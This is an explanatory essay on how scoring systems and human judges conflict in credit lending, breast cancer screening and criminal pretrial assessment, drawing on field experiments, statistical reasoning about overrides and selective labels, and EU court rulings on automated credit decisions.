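# When AI and human judgement conflict in credit scoring, medical diagnosis and criminal sentencing

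## What a scoring system and a human judge each know

A scoring system uses statistics or machine learning to turn data about a person into a probability, a score or a recommendation. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, hospitals use them to look for disease in medical images, and courts use them to estimate who is likely to be arrested again. A loan officer, doctor or judge often forms a view of the same person. A conflict is a case in which the system's output and the human's own judgement would lead to different decisions. If the human then departs from the system's recommendation, this is called an override.

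Credit scoring is older than the current interest in AI. Large American retailers and finance companies began to score credit applicants in the late 1950s, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), and most of the country's largest banks did the same by the end of the 1970s. No sharp line separates those early formulas from what is now called AI. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that some regression techniques used for decades could arguably count as AI.

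Whether to believe the human or the system when they disagree depends on the information each has, and the system's information depends on how its developers built it.

### Building a scoring system

A developer starts with past cases whose outcomes are on record. Each case has features, which are recorded facts available before the outcome. A fitting procedure finds the weights on those features that best reproduce the recorded outcomes, and the resulting model returns a score for a new person. Somebody then sets a threshold, the score at which the decision changes.

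In credit, the past cases are old accounts and the outcome is default. Most borrowers repay, so the difficulty is to collect enough failures; the Federal Reserve Board reports a rule of thumb of at least 1,500 defaults. Credit records can yield hundreds of features, but a typical model keeps only eight to fifteen. The developer cuts each one into ranges (for example, a borrower may be using less than 50% of the available credit, between 50% and 90%, or more than 90%) and gives each range a fixed number of points. The points usually come from logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of default as a weighted sum:

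log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are the features and the w's are the fitted weights. The developer tests the model on accounts that were not used to fit it and then rescales the sum into a convenient number. The most common version of the FICO score, the best-known American credit score, runs from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for safer borrowers. Each lender chooses its own cut-off.

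For breast cancer, the past cases are mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes Vara MG, a commercial system used at 12 German screening sites. Its developers trained and validated neural networks on more than 2 million images. The labels (normal, benign or malignant) came from radiologists' reports and annotations and from biopsies, and later screenings confirmed the images labelled normal. A network of this type extracts its own features from the pixels, so no one drew up a list of them. The system returns a score between 0 and 1, and the developers set two thresholds. Roughly the lowest-scoring 60% of examinations receive a "normal" tag, the highest 1.5% can trigger an alert, and the rest carry no mark.

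Suppose a court wants to estimate the chance of re-arrest within two years. The developer takes people whom courts or prisons released at least two years ago, records their age and criminal history at release, marks who was arrested again within two years, and fits a model. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use before trial, follows the same pattern over a shorter period. It estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested while awaiting trial. APPR, the initiative that supports courts in using the tool, says in its *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* that the PSA uses nine factors, including age, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear. The PSA converts points for these factors to two scales from 1 to 6 and separately flags an elevated likelihood of arrest for a violent offence. Each jurisdiction sets its own thresholds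 in a table that links scores to suggested conditions of release, and the judge can depart from it.

Many court and credit tools are simple formulas. The PSA's point system is public, and anyone with the defendant's record could work out the score on paper. Image readers are opaque, meaning that even a user with full access to the network could not tell from it why one mammogram scored 0.9. Language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it, differ even more from a credit formula. A general-purpose language model is not fitted to a single outcome such as default or cancer, and a diagnosis is only one of the many things it can write.

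### How human judgement differs

The most obvious difference is the evidence each side uses. A scoring system uses only what its developers chose to record. A judge with a PSA score typically also knows the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence, and details of the defendant's family, work and housing, as APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* points out, and may hear from the victim. A doctor sees how ill the patient looks. The usual argument for letting people overrule scores is that they have contextual information, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks.

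A fact that looks relevant may add nothing to the prediction. When the PSA's developers tried adding information from interviews with defendants, the predictions did not improve, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). That result concerns interview answers added to a formula across many cases. It does not show whether a judge can make good use of one telling fact in one case. The machine can also have the advantage in evidence. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making to Investigate Human-ML Complementarity* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) notes that people are worse than software at perceiving small differences in numerical values. In lending, the two bodies of evidence overlap heavily. Loan officers ordinarily read the same credit records, and many also consult a credit score, so their agreement with the formula is weaker confirmation than it looks.

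Models and people also generalise differently from past cases. A model draws on many cases of one narrow type, each described by the same limited set of facts. A person has seen fewer such cases but also draws on a lifetime of other experience and on beliefs about what causes what. According to Rastogi and colleagues, this causal thinking lets people learn from one or two examples but also leads them to see causes in coincidences. Statistical patterns from large datasets are often more reliable, until conditions change. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on mammograms from five British screening services. It flagged 6.3% of the women imaged on an older model of X-ray machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model from the same manufacturer.

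The difference between a scoring system and a human judge is sometimes described as judging a member of a group versus judging an individual, but this contrast is less clear than it sounds because both rely on comparisons with other people. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss a skilled driver who pays a high insurance premium because red sports cars crash often. The driver objects to being lumped in with the others. But an insurer that installs a recording device in the car and lowers the premium after seeing careful driving still compares the driver with other people, now those whose devices recorded similar habits. Similarly, a doctor who thinks a patient is a special case relies on what she knows of other patients who were special in that way, so her advantage over the formula,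 if she has one, is a better choice of comparison.

A credit formula is more consistent than loan officers are. It gives the same score whenever the inputs are the same, while two officers with different experience may look at different factors and make different trade-offs. Officers also tend to use cut-offs, so an application that exceeds the maximum ratio of debt to income may be rejected without anyone reading the rest. In a points system, a strength elsewhere can make up for the high ratio. However, a consistent rule can still be a bad one. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. A flawed formula also repeats its mistake in every case with the same features, while the mistakes of many loan officers differ from one another.

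People are better than scoring systems at noticing that a case is unusual. The same textbook chapter describes a system for deciding which ill people should receive a state-funded carer. Its form asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. Anyone reading the full file would have seen that the answer defeated the purpose of the question. In lending, a person reading an application may spot an error in the credit record that a formula would process as if it were correct. In 2007, the Federal Reserve Board found that lenders still relied on judgement alone for multimillion-dollar business loans, whose circumstances tend to be unique.

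People can also give reasons, which others can then dispute. When Kelly and colleagues tested their system in London, they found that the national screening software required an "assessment reason" for each recall, which the AI does not provide. But the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, quoted by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, argues that institutions demand reasons because human deciders are themselves inscrutable and prone to error, and that nobody expects an accurate report of their thinking. On that view, a reason is useful mainly because someone else can check it against the facts.

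### What a score is worth as evidence

Suppose a system reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer. The base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the whole group, is 0.6%. The system flags 80% of the women who have cancer (its sensitivity) and clears 97% of those who do not (its specificity).

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 298 | 346 |
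| Cleared | 12 | 9,642 | 9,654 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Of the 346 alarms, 48 are right, or about 14%. This share is the positive predictive value. With b for the base rate, it follows from the formula

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The numbers are close to those of actual screening. Among the 461,818 women in the study by Eisemann and colleagues, doctors diagnosed cancer in 6.2 per 1,000, and 14.9% of the women called back for further tests turned out to have it. Radiologists took part in all of those decisions, so the 14.9% figure is low because the disease is rare, not because of anything particular to machines.

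An alarm in the example is strong evidence of cancer, since it raises the probability from 0.6% to 14%, a factor of 23. Yet a radiologist who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right about 86% of them and miss 48 cancers. Being right in most conflicts is therefore a poor test of who should prevail. The base rate matters as much as the quality of the system. If 1,000 of the 10,000 women had cancer, as might happen in a clinic for women with symptoms, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 800 true alarms and 270 false ones, so about 75% of alarms would be right.

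Calibration, a different property, means that a system's stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the people scored at 20% have the outcome. A calibrated system can still be useless. One that assigned a probability of 0.6% to every woman in the example would be perfectly calibrated but would identify no cases. A score can also rank people well without being a probability. Kelly and colleagues found that the Google system was not perfectly calibrated to generate a probability of disease, so a user cannot simply read a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance of cancer. Credit scores also have to be translated into probabilities. According to figures from FICO's maker cited by the Federal Reserve Board, about 40% of new accounts went seriously wrong when the borrower's score was below 520, and fewer than 1% when it was 760 or more.

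All these measures depend on what counts as the outcome. The system's sensitivity was 54% when Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer found within 39 months of the screening, and 91% when they counted only the cancers found by the screening itself.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Research since the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954 has repeatedly found that statistical models predict better than people do. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, accepts that finding but describes a gap in the data behind many newer models, known as the problem of selective labels, in which a human decision often determines whether anyone observes the outcome. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the case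 of a judge who detains a defendant, so that nobody can learn whether that person would have been arrested while free. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when only the patients whom doctors sent for a definitive test have a known diagnosis.

The developer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome Y given the features X. The data yield P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that the human made the decision that reveals the outcome. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files, and 50 of them would default. A loan officer meets them all and lends to the 40 who seem steady, of whom 10 default. The bank's records now show a 25% default rate for such files, and a model fitted to those records will predict 25% for the next applicant with the same file,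 even one she would have turned away. The estimate is distorted because she used information that is missing from the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this complication as central to any comparison of algorithms with human deciders. The problem remains when the model makes the decisions. In the setting of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the lender sees outcomes only for people whom the current model accepted, and those outcomes are then the data available for the next model.

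The gap in recorded outcomes can be large. The developers of the PSA collected 1.5 million cases but could use only about half, because in the others the defendant had been in jail or the data were incomplete. The gap is worst where human and machine disagree. The outcome becomes known when a judge releases someone with a high score, but not when a judge detains someone with a low score. Old mammography records lack outcomes for the women whom only the AI would have flagged, since no doctor called them back at the time.

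### Four sources of conflict

A person's judgement can conflict with a scoring system's output because the two use different evidence, answer different questions or give different weight to the harms of error, or because one of them is based on a mistaken reading of the evidence. Each cause calls for a different response.

The simplest conflicts arise when the judge and the formula use different evidence. For example, a judge may have heard an employer testify that a job is waiting for the defendant, which the formula has no field for. Both conclusions may be reasonable given the evidence behind them. It then makes sense to ask how much the extra fact should change the estimate. Sometimes, as with the PSA interviews, it may be very little.

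A scoring system and a human judge may not disagree if they are answering different questions. Courts are concerned with crime, but their tools usually predict arrest, and many crimes never lead to one. Rastogi and colleagues cite a hospital tool that used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate how much care the patient needed. Doctors understand need quite differently, and the substitution contributed to worse decisions for black patients. Rastogi and colleagues also mention bankers who care about keeping a client as well as the risk of default. A banker who approves a loan against the score to keep a client is not necessarily disputing the score.

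The threshold for recalling a woman after screening depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a cancer is k times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, it makes sense to recall whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 1 / (k + 1). This threshold is about 3% when k is 30 and about 9% when k is 10. If a radiologist uses one of these thresholds and a system uses the other, they will reach opposite decisions about a woman even when both put her chance of cancer at 5%. Their disagreement is then not evidence about whether she has cancer. The Google system's developers, for example, chose a threshold that prioritised sensitivity and accepted more recalls.

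The remaining conflicts are plain errors, where the evidence was sufficient but one side drew the wrong conclusion from it. A tired radiologist can overlook a shadow, and a system trained on older images can flag too many newer ones. In the London trial, for example, the AI at first flagged 11.3% of women at one service, where the first human reader flagged 3.8%, and the researchers had to reset the threshold. In such cases, it matters a great deal how reliable each side is on the question and whether the human should treat the system as an equal or as an authority. Philosophers have concentrated on these issues.

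The record of a decision seldom shows why the judge and the tool disagreed. A judge who releases a defendant with a high score may have information that the tool lacks, may be considering the risk of violence where the tool predicts any arrest, may give more weight to avoiding needless detention, or may have been swayed by the defendant's charm. The court's data records all four as the same override.

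## Car loans decided by people and by formulas

In 2013 one of the ten largest American car lenders introduced an automated system for underwriting (deciding whether to lend and on what terms). The firm kept its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application to a person or the system, with equal odds. Random assignment matters because a lender that sends its hardest cases to its staff will see more defaults among the loans those staff approve, however well they judge. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) analysed the results in *Rise of the Machines*. According to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021, the firm randomly assigned about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to about 140,000 loans.

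A car buyer applies for the loan at the dealership, and the dealer sends the application to several lenders, which bid for it by offering terms. At this firm, human underwriters used written guidelines to place each applicant in a risk tier, and everyone in a tier got the same interest rate. The automated system put the applicant's details into an equation whose weights came from a regression on past defaults, according to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues. The system is therefore much closer to an ordinary credit score than to the networks that read mammograms. The underwriters may also have had information that the equation did not use, since *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the study, mentions that dealers sometimes gave them additional information in support of a borrower.

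### Where the equation did better

Jansen and colleagues measured profit as a share of the money the lender put into the loan. Profit was 26.4% with human underwriters and 2.7 percentage points higher with the equation, a relative improvement of 10.2%. About 40% of the loans were still running when the study ended, so the researchers forecast the remaining payments with their own machine-learning models. The result does not depend on those forecasts, since the gap was 2.5 points for the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term fell within the study period.

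The equation's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%, even though their interest rates were higher (by 0.44 points, on an average of about 19%). Higher rates alone would normally lead to more defaults, so the equation seems to have been better at distinguishing risky borrowers from safe ones.

A common argument for human underwriters is that they can make sense of messy cases, such as a borrower with a poor record and heavy debts. The experiment points the other way. The appendix divides borrowers into thirds by credit score and by the ratio of debt to income, and gives the equation's advantage in profit for each combination, in percentage points:

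| | Low score | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
| Medium debt | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| Low debt | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

The advantage was largest for borrowers with low scores and high debts. According to the published abstract, people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the table shows a gap of 2.64 points for borrowers with high scores and little debt.

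The researchers also measured how complex each loan was. They fitted models to more than 15 years of earlier loans and called a loan complex if those models tended to be badly wrong about loans like it. The equation's advantage grew with complexity. This is surprising because a model's errors are largest where the recorded facts explain least, and a person's additional knowledge should help most in those cases.

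Some of the gap has little to do with the ability to judge risk. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for high-risk loans worth more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters made unusually many loans just below that limit. There, the gap in profit rose to 7.5 points, and the equation's loans were 8 points less likely to default within three years. In her conference comments on *Rise of the Machines*, the economist Sasha Indarte (2021) pointed to the underwriters' pay. She reported that they received an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter who offers a risky borrower a low rate may know that the loan is a poor one but still want to win the auction.

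In that case the underwriter's and the equation's decisions serve different goals rather than reflecting different views of the borrower. Indarte also asked whether complex loans are easier to manipulate, which would make the equation's advantage on them weaker evidence that people handle complexity badly. She proposed checking whether the underwriters beat the equation at maximising their own pay. The clustering below 125% cannot account for the whole gap, since the equation still earned 2.3 points more on loans near that threshold but not just below it, although the payment per contract applied to those loans too.

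According to the appendix, the interest rates set by underwriters varied slightly more than the equation's, after adjusting for the recorded features of each loan. If this extra variation had come from useful knowledge about individual borrowers, the underwriters' loans should have had higher profits or fewer defaults.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The experiment belongs to a line of research that began in 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men released on parole in Illinois. Burgess scored each man on 21 facts, such as his work record and type of offence, and gave him one point for every fact that went with success on parole. A table then showed how often men with similar totals had broken the terms of their release. The method followed the same idea as a modern credit score but was cruder, because it gave every fact the same weight.

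The comparison between human judgement and formulas takes its name from Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a person combines the evidence mentally to reach a conclusion, while statistical prediction uses a fixed rule. Both methods can use the same kinds of evidence. A psychologist's impression of a patient can go into a formula as a number, and a clinician can base a judgement on test scores alone. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods on the same question, and in all but one the statistical method did about as well or better.

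*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, is the largest review of the psychological and medical evidence, covering 136 studies. Clinicians did clearly better in eight. Formulas did clearly better in about half of the other 128, and the rest were rough ties. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and the clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. The many ties mean that a formula will often be no more accurate than the expert it might replace, though it is usually cheaper.

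*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) estimates that profits rose by roughly $1,000 per loan at a large car finance company after it adopted automated credit scoring. About half of the gain came from screening out high-risk borrowers and half from offering larger loans to safer ones. The company did not assign applications at random, so other changes at the time could have contributed to the gain, but the later experiment removes that doubt.

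### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for sometimes ignoring the formula. Suppose an equation uses a professor's age, interests and habits to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data, but a person who knows about the injury can see that he probably won't go.

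The example works because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question without any theory about the professor's character. Most exceptions lack these features. A 90% probability that he goes means odds of 9 to 1. To make him more likely to stay at home than go, a new fact must be more than nine times as common among otherwise similar people who stay at home as among those who go out. A broken leg easily passes that test. If the professor merely looks tired, and tiredness is twice as common among those who stay at home, the odds fall to 9 to 2 and he still has an 82% chance of going.

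In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who can overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and so introduce more errors than they correct. One likely reason is that almost every loan application contains something unusual, so an underwriter who looks for a special circumstance will usually find one. Another is that the formula may already reflect that circumstance indirectly. A borrower's recent divorce is not in the credit file, but the missed payments that followed are, so an underwriter who marks the borrower down for the divorce counts the same trouble twice. A third is poor feedback, since an underwriter who rejects an applicant the formula would have approved never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

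A loan officer who recognises every real exception to a formula can still make decisions less accurate if she also sees exceptions that aren't there. Suppose a formula is right on 900 of 1,000 applications. In 20 of its 100 errors, the applicant has the equivalent of a broken leg, and the loan officer spots all 20. She also overrides the formula on 60 other applications, for reasons that have no bearing on repayment. The formula was right about roughly 55 of those 60 and wrong about 5. Her overrides therefore correct 25 errors and introduce 55 new ones, and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

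### What a disagreement shows on average

The car loan experiment shows whether people or the equation did better overall. But no application went to both, so the experiment cannot show how often they would have disagreed or how often each would have been right when they did. If both judge the same cases, a simple formula connects overall performance to these two quantities.

Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, such as "will repay" and "will default". Let m be the share of cases that the model gets right, h the share that the human gets right, and d the share on which they disagree. In a disagreement, exactly one of them is right. Call the share of all cases in which only the model is right a, and the share in which only the human is right b. Then

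a + b = d

When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases add the same amount to m and to h. Any difference in accuracy must come from the disagreements:

a − b = m − h

Adding the two equations gives a = (d + m − h) / 2. Dividing by d gives the share of disagreements in which the model is right:

a / d = 1/2 + (m − h) / (2d)

Suppose a model and a human judge the same 1,000 cases, and the model is right in 90% of them and the human in 80%. If they disagree on 260 cases, the model is right in 180 of them and the human in 80, so the model is right in 69% of the disagreements. If they disagree on only 120 cases, the model is right in 110 and the human in 10, which raises the model's share to 92%.

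If a model is right 90% of the time and a loan officer 80%, they will disagree in 26% of cases when their mistakes are independent (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26). If they disagree in only 12%, the officer shares most of the model's mistakes, as might happen when both use the same credit file. An officer who rarely disagrees with a more accurate model is therefore not necessarily disagreeing in the right cases. At these accuracy levels, the less often the two disagree, the more likely the model is to be right when they do.

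The result is an average over all disagreements, so it doesn't show how often the formula is right in any particular kind. In the example of the 1,000 applications, m is 0.90, h is 0.87 and d is 0.08, so the formula is right in about 69% of the conflicts. But the officer was right in all 20 conflicts where she had found a real exception. If she could tell these from the other 60, she should override the formula only in those 20. The 69% is a reason for her to doubt herself when she has only a feeling that the case is special, but not when she has just learned that the applicant's income was mistyped.

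The formula also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose a lender earns $2,000 on a repaid loan and loses $8,000 on a default. The model would approve 100 applicants whom the officer would refuse, and 69 of them would repay. Approving all 100 would earn $138,000 and lose $248,000. The lender should follow the officer, although the model is right more than twice as often about these applicants, because with these gains and losses a loan is worth making only if the chance of repayment exceeds 80%.

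### Lenders who can adjust the score

Indarte asked whether formulas would do worse in markets where lenders rely more on soft information, the industry's term for knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as a number. Two studies of business lending help answer this. In both, the human had the machine's recommendation and could change it.

For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a platform that provides credit scores to trade creditors, which are suppliers that let customers pay after delivery. A neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time, and the platform turned the prediction into a score and a recommended credit limit. The study covered 428 suppliers and almost 500,000 customers. In November 2018, a random half of the suppliers received a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit and an instruction to use it for their "expertise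 and private information". The other half saw the recommendation as before.

On average, suppliers given the slider saw a 13% larger reduction in late payments over the following two months because of it than suppliers without it. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total, and their increases were larger than their cuts. Suppliers' notes on their customers suggest what they knew. In one case, a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been generous with its terms from the start. Suppliers were more likely to have written such notes about customers whose credit differed greatly from the recommendation.

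The benefit came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones with a social media presence, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had more late payments. The score was designed only to predict payment, but some suppliers seem to have knowingly accepted a worse risk to win a sale, since those with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in orders across all their customers.

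Suppliers without the slider also had some freedom to ignore the machine's recommendation, so the experiment did not compare human judgement with the machine alone. Credit across the whole sample differed from the recommendation by an average of 62%. Costello and colleagues could not observe the slider and inferred its use from the amounts lent. They chose their groups of customers after the fact, although earlier theory guided the choice, and two months is a short time to judge credit. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board. With those reservations, the results support the narrow claim that suppliers who know their customers can improve on a score when the model has little public information to use.

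A more recent study, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), examined loans approved in 2024 by officers at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI system draws on more than 20,000 variables and uses language models and image recognition for some of the material. It recommends whether to approve each loan, and the amount, interest rate and term. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The company had let the AI decide alone until mid-2023, but a legal cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers more. The system then refused so many applicants that the business could not grow, so the company brought people back.

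The officers often overrode the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with their estimate of what following the AI's recommendation would have earned. The officers' decisions earned more in 52% of cases, but on average they reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because the bad decisions lost more than the good ones gained.

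The results varied widely around the average, with the middle half spanning more than six percentage points. Officers added more value when their written comments showed soft information, such as an explanation of a lawsuit or the prospect of help from the borrower's family. Soft information mattered most when they overrode a refusal. Officers added less value when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had fallen behind their colleagues in the number of loans approved, and when they did not know the borrower's industry. They also did slightly worse in the half hour before dinner. Limits on attention and experience explained more of the variation than soft information did. These are correlations, and the data contain only loans that an officer approved, so they exclude any money officers saved the company by turning down applicants whom the AI would have accepted.

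How a lender asks its staff to use a recommendation may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, published as *The Power of Disagreement*, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. This is compatible with the research on false exceptions, because an officer who examines a recommendation closely may come to agree with it, and may also notice that her own reason for an override is weak.

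### Applicants the lender refused

To calculate how often a model or a loan officer is right, a lender needs to know whether refused applicants would have repaid. Jansen and colleagues could compare only the loans that the model and the loan officers made, and Indarte noted that they lacked data on rejected applicants. Techniques for filling this gap are called reject inference.

In the simplest technique, the lender fits a model to accepted applicants, uses it to predict how the refused ones would have behaved, adds these predictions to the data as if they were real outcomes, and fits the model again. Another version gives extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the refused ones. Both assume that two applicants with the same file carry the same risk, whether or not the lender accepted them. This assumption fails if a loan officer used information outside the file. In the earlier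 example of 100 identical files, the model predicts a default rate of 25% for the 60 people the officer turned away. The true rate is 67% (40 of the 60), and the lender cannot discover this by reanalysing the same records.

Some lenders therefore assume that refused applicants are more likely to default than their files suggest, and raise their predicted default rate by a fixed factor. The adjusted rate may be more accurate, but the factor is a guess. A lender can get real evidence by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though this will lead to some extra defaults.

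It can also look at how refused applicants handled other debts. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson did this in a study of American mortgages. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, they used anonymised credit data on 50 million people to check whether people refused a mortgage kept up with other loans, such as car loans. Repayment of these loans closely tracks repayment of mortgages. The method does not cover people who could not borrow from anyone, and a person who keeps up with a small car loan might still fail to keep up with a large mortgage.

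Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that credit scores are less precise for groups that American lenders have historically underserved (low-income and minority borrowers, according to Stanford HAI's account). In these groups, people with the same score differ more in how likely they are to repay. Blattner and Nelson traced this mainly to the credit reports themselves, rather than to the use of a single model that fits the majority best or the ban on using characteristics such as race. Many people in these groups have thin files, with few accounts and a short history, which gives any model less information.

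A thin file contains too few payments to distinguish borrowers reliably. Suppose one borrower misses 5% of her payments in the long run and another misses 10%. After 12 payments, the first has a 54% chance of a spotless record and the second has a 28% chance, so a spotless record does little to tell them apart. After 240 payments, the first will have missed about 12 and the second about 24, and a lender can usually see the difference. Until then, a well-built model gives both of them a score close to the average for people with similar files, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

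A person might uncover information that nobody recorded, which even a more sophisticated algorithm cannot do. If an applicant with a single credit card shows a loan officer three years of rent receipts, the estimate could change considerably. The suppliers who improved on their scores did so for the customers the platform had the least data on. By contrast, a borrower with a long record of missed payments has a low score because the model has plenty of evidence. The car lender's underwriters did worst against the equation when they lent to people with low scores and heavy debts.

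## Refused borrowers and the reasons they are owed

A refused borrower who wants to show a lender what her file leaves out must first find out what the lender relied on. This is hard when the lender bought the score from another company, because the lender may not know how the company calculated it, and the company can say that it did not make the decision to refuse her. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, has ruled on this arrangement twice.

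### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with credit scores. It sent one lender negative information about a woman called OQ in the court papers, and the lender refused her a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the contract decisions.

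Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The court rejected the reading that the German credit agency SCHUFA's calculation falls outside the article because only the bank decides. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

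The judges also noted that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain its reasoning to OQ, because on that reading it had made no decision. The bank would have to give her an explanation only if its own decision counted as automated, and even then it generally could not, because it did not have the information.

The ruling does not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The judges left the German court to check whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

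The ruling settles who made the decision for the purposes of the GDPR. Whether the bank's employee also judged the borrower depends on her reasons for the refusal. She has judged the borrower only if her own reading of the file could have changed the result. If she refuses OQ because the score is low, she may well believe that OQ is a bad risk, but SCHUFA holds all the evidence for that belief. She has judged only that SCHUFA's scores are usually right and that this one belongs to the right person.

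A high rate of refusal among applicants with low scores is good but imperfect evidence that an officer's review could not have changed the outcome. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 such applicants. Its officers may be copying the score, or they may be reading each file and reaching the same view. The bank could find out by giving them the same files without the scores. If they then refused only 700, the score would account for at least 280 of the refusals.

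### What the person scored can demand

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency objected that this was a trade secret. It did disclose a score, which suggested very good credit despite the refusal, and said that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting".

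A Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert's answer included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate.

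The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet this standard, because most people could not follow it. The agency must tell her which of her data it used, and it cannot refuse to explain the calculation on the grounds that it is too complicated. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much CK may see. Austrian law could not exclude such material from disclosure as a rule.

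The judges derived this right from the GDPR's rights to contest an automated decision and to put one's own point of view, because CK could do neither effectively without knowing the reasons for the decision. But an explanation she can follow may still be false. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, yet the Vienna court saw clear signs that the information did not match the facts. The expert's list would have let CK test the explanation herself. The CJEU did not require everything on it, so where the agency can keep its method secret, CK depends on a court or regulator to check the explanation.

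### European and American rules in late 2026

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, as part of a package described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. One change is meant to rule out the argument that an automated decision is never "necessary" for a contract if a loan officer could have made the same decision.

Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have been less sure. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed an early Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. A later draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored some of them in May. According to Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), this draft kept the phrase "right not to be subject", on which the SCHUFA ruling rests, and moved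 the point about necessity into a recital, an explanatory passage without the force of an article. Barczentewicz writes for a think tank that had supported much of the Commission's reform.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explains that talks can begin once the European Parliament has adopted its own position. The two rulings still apply for now.

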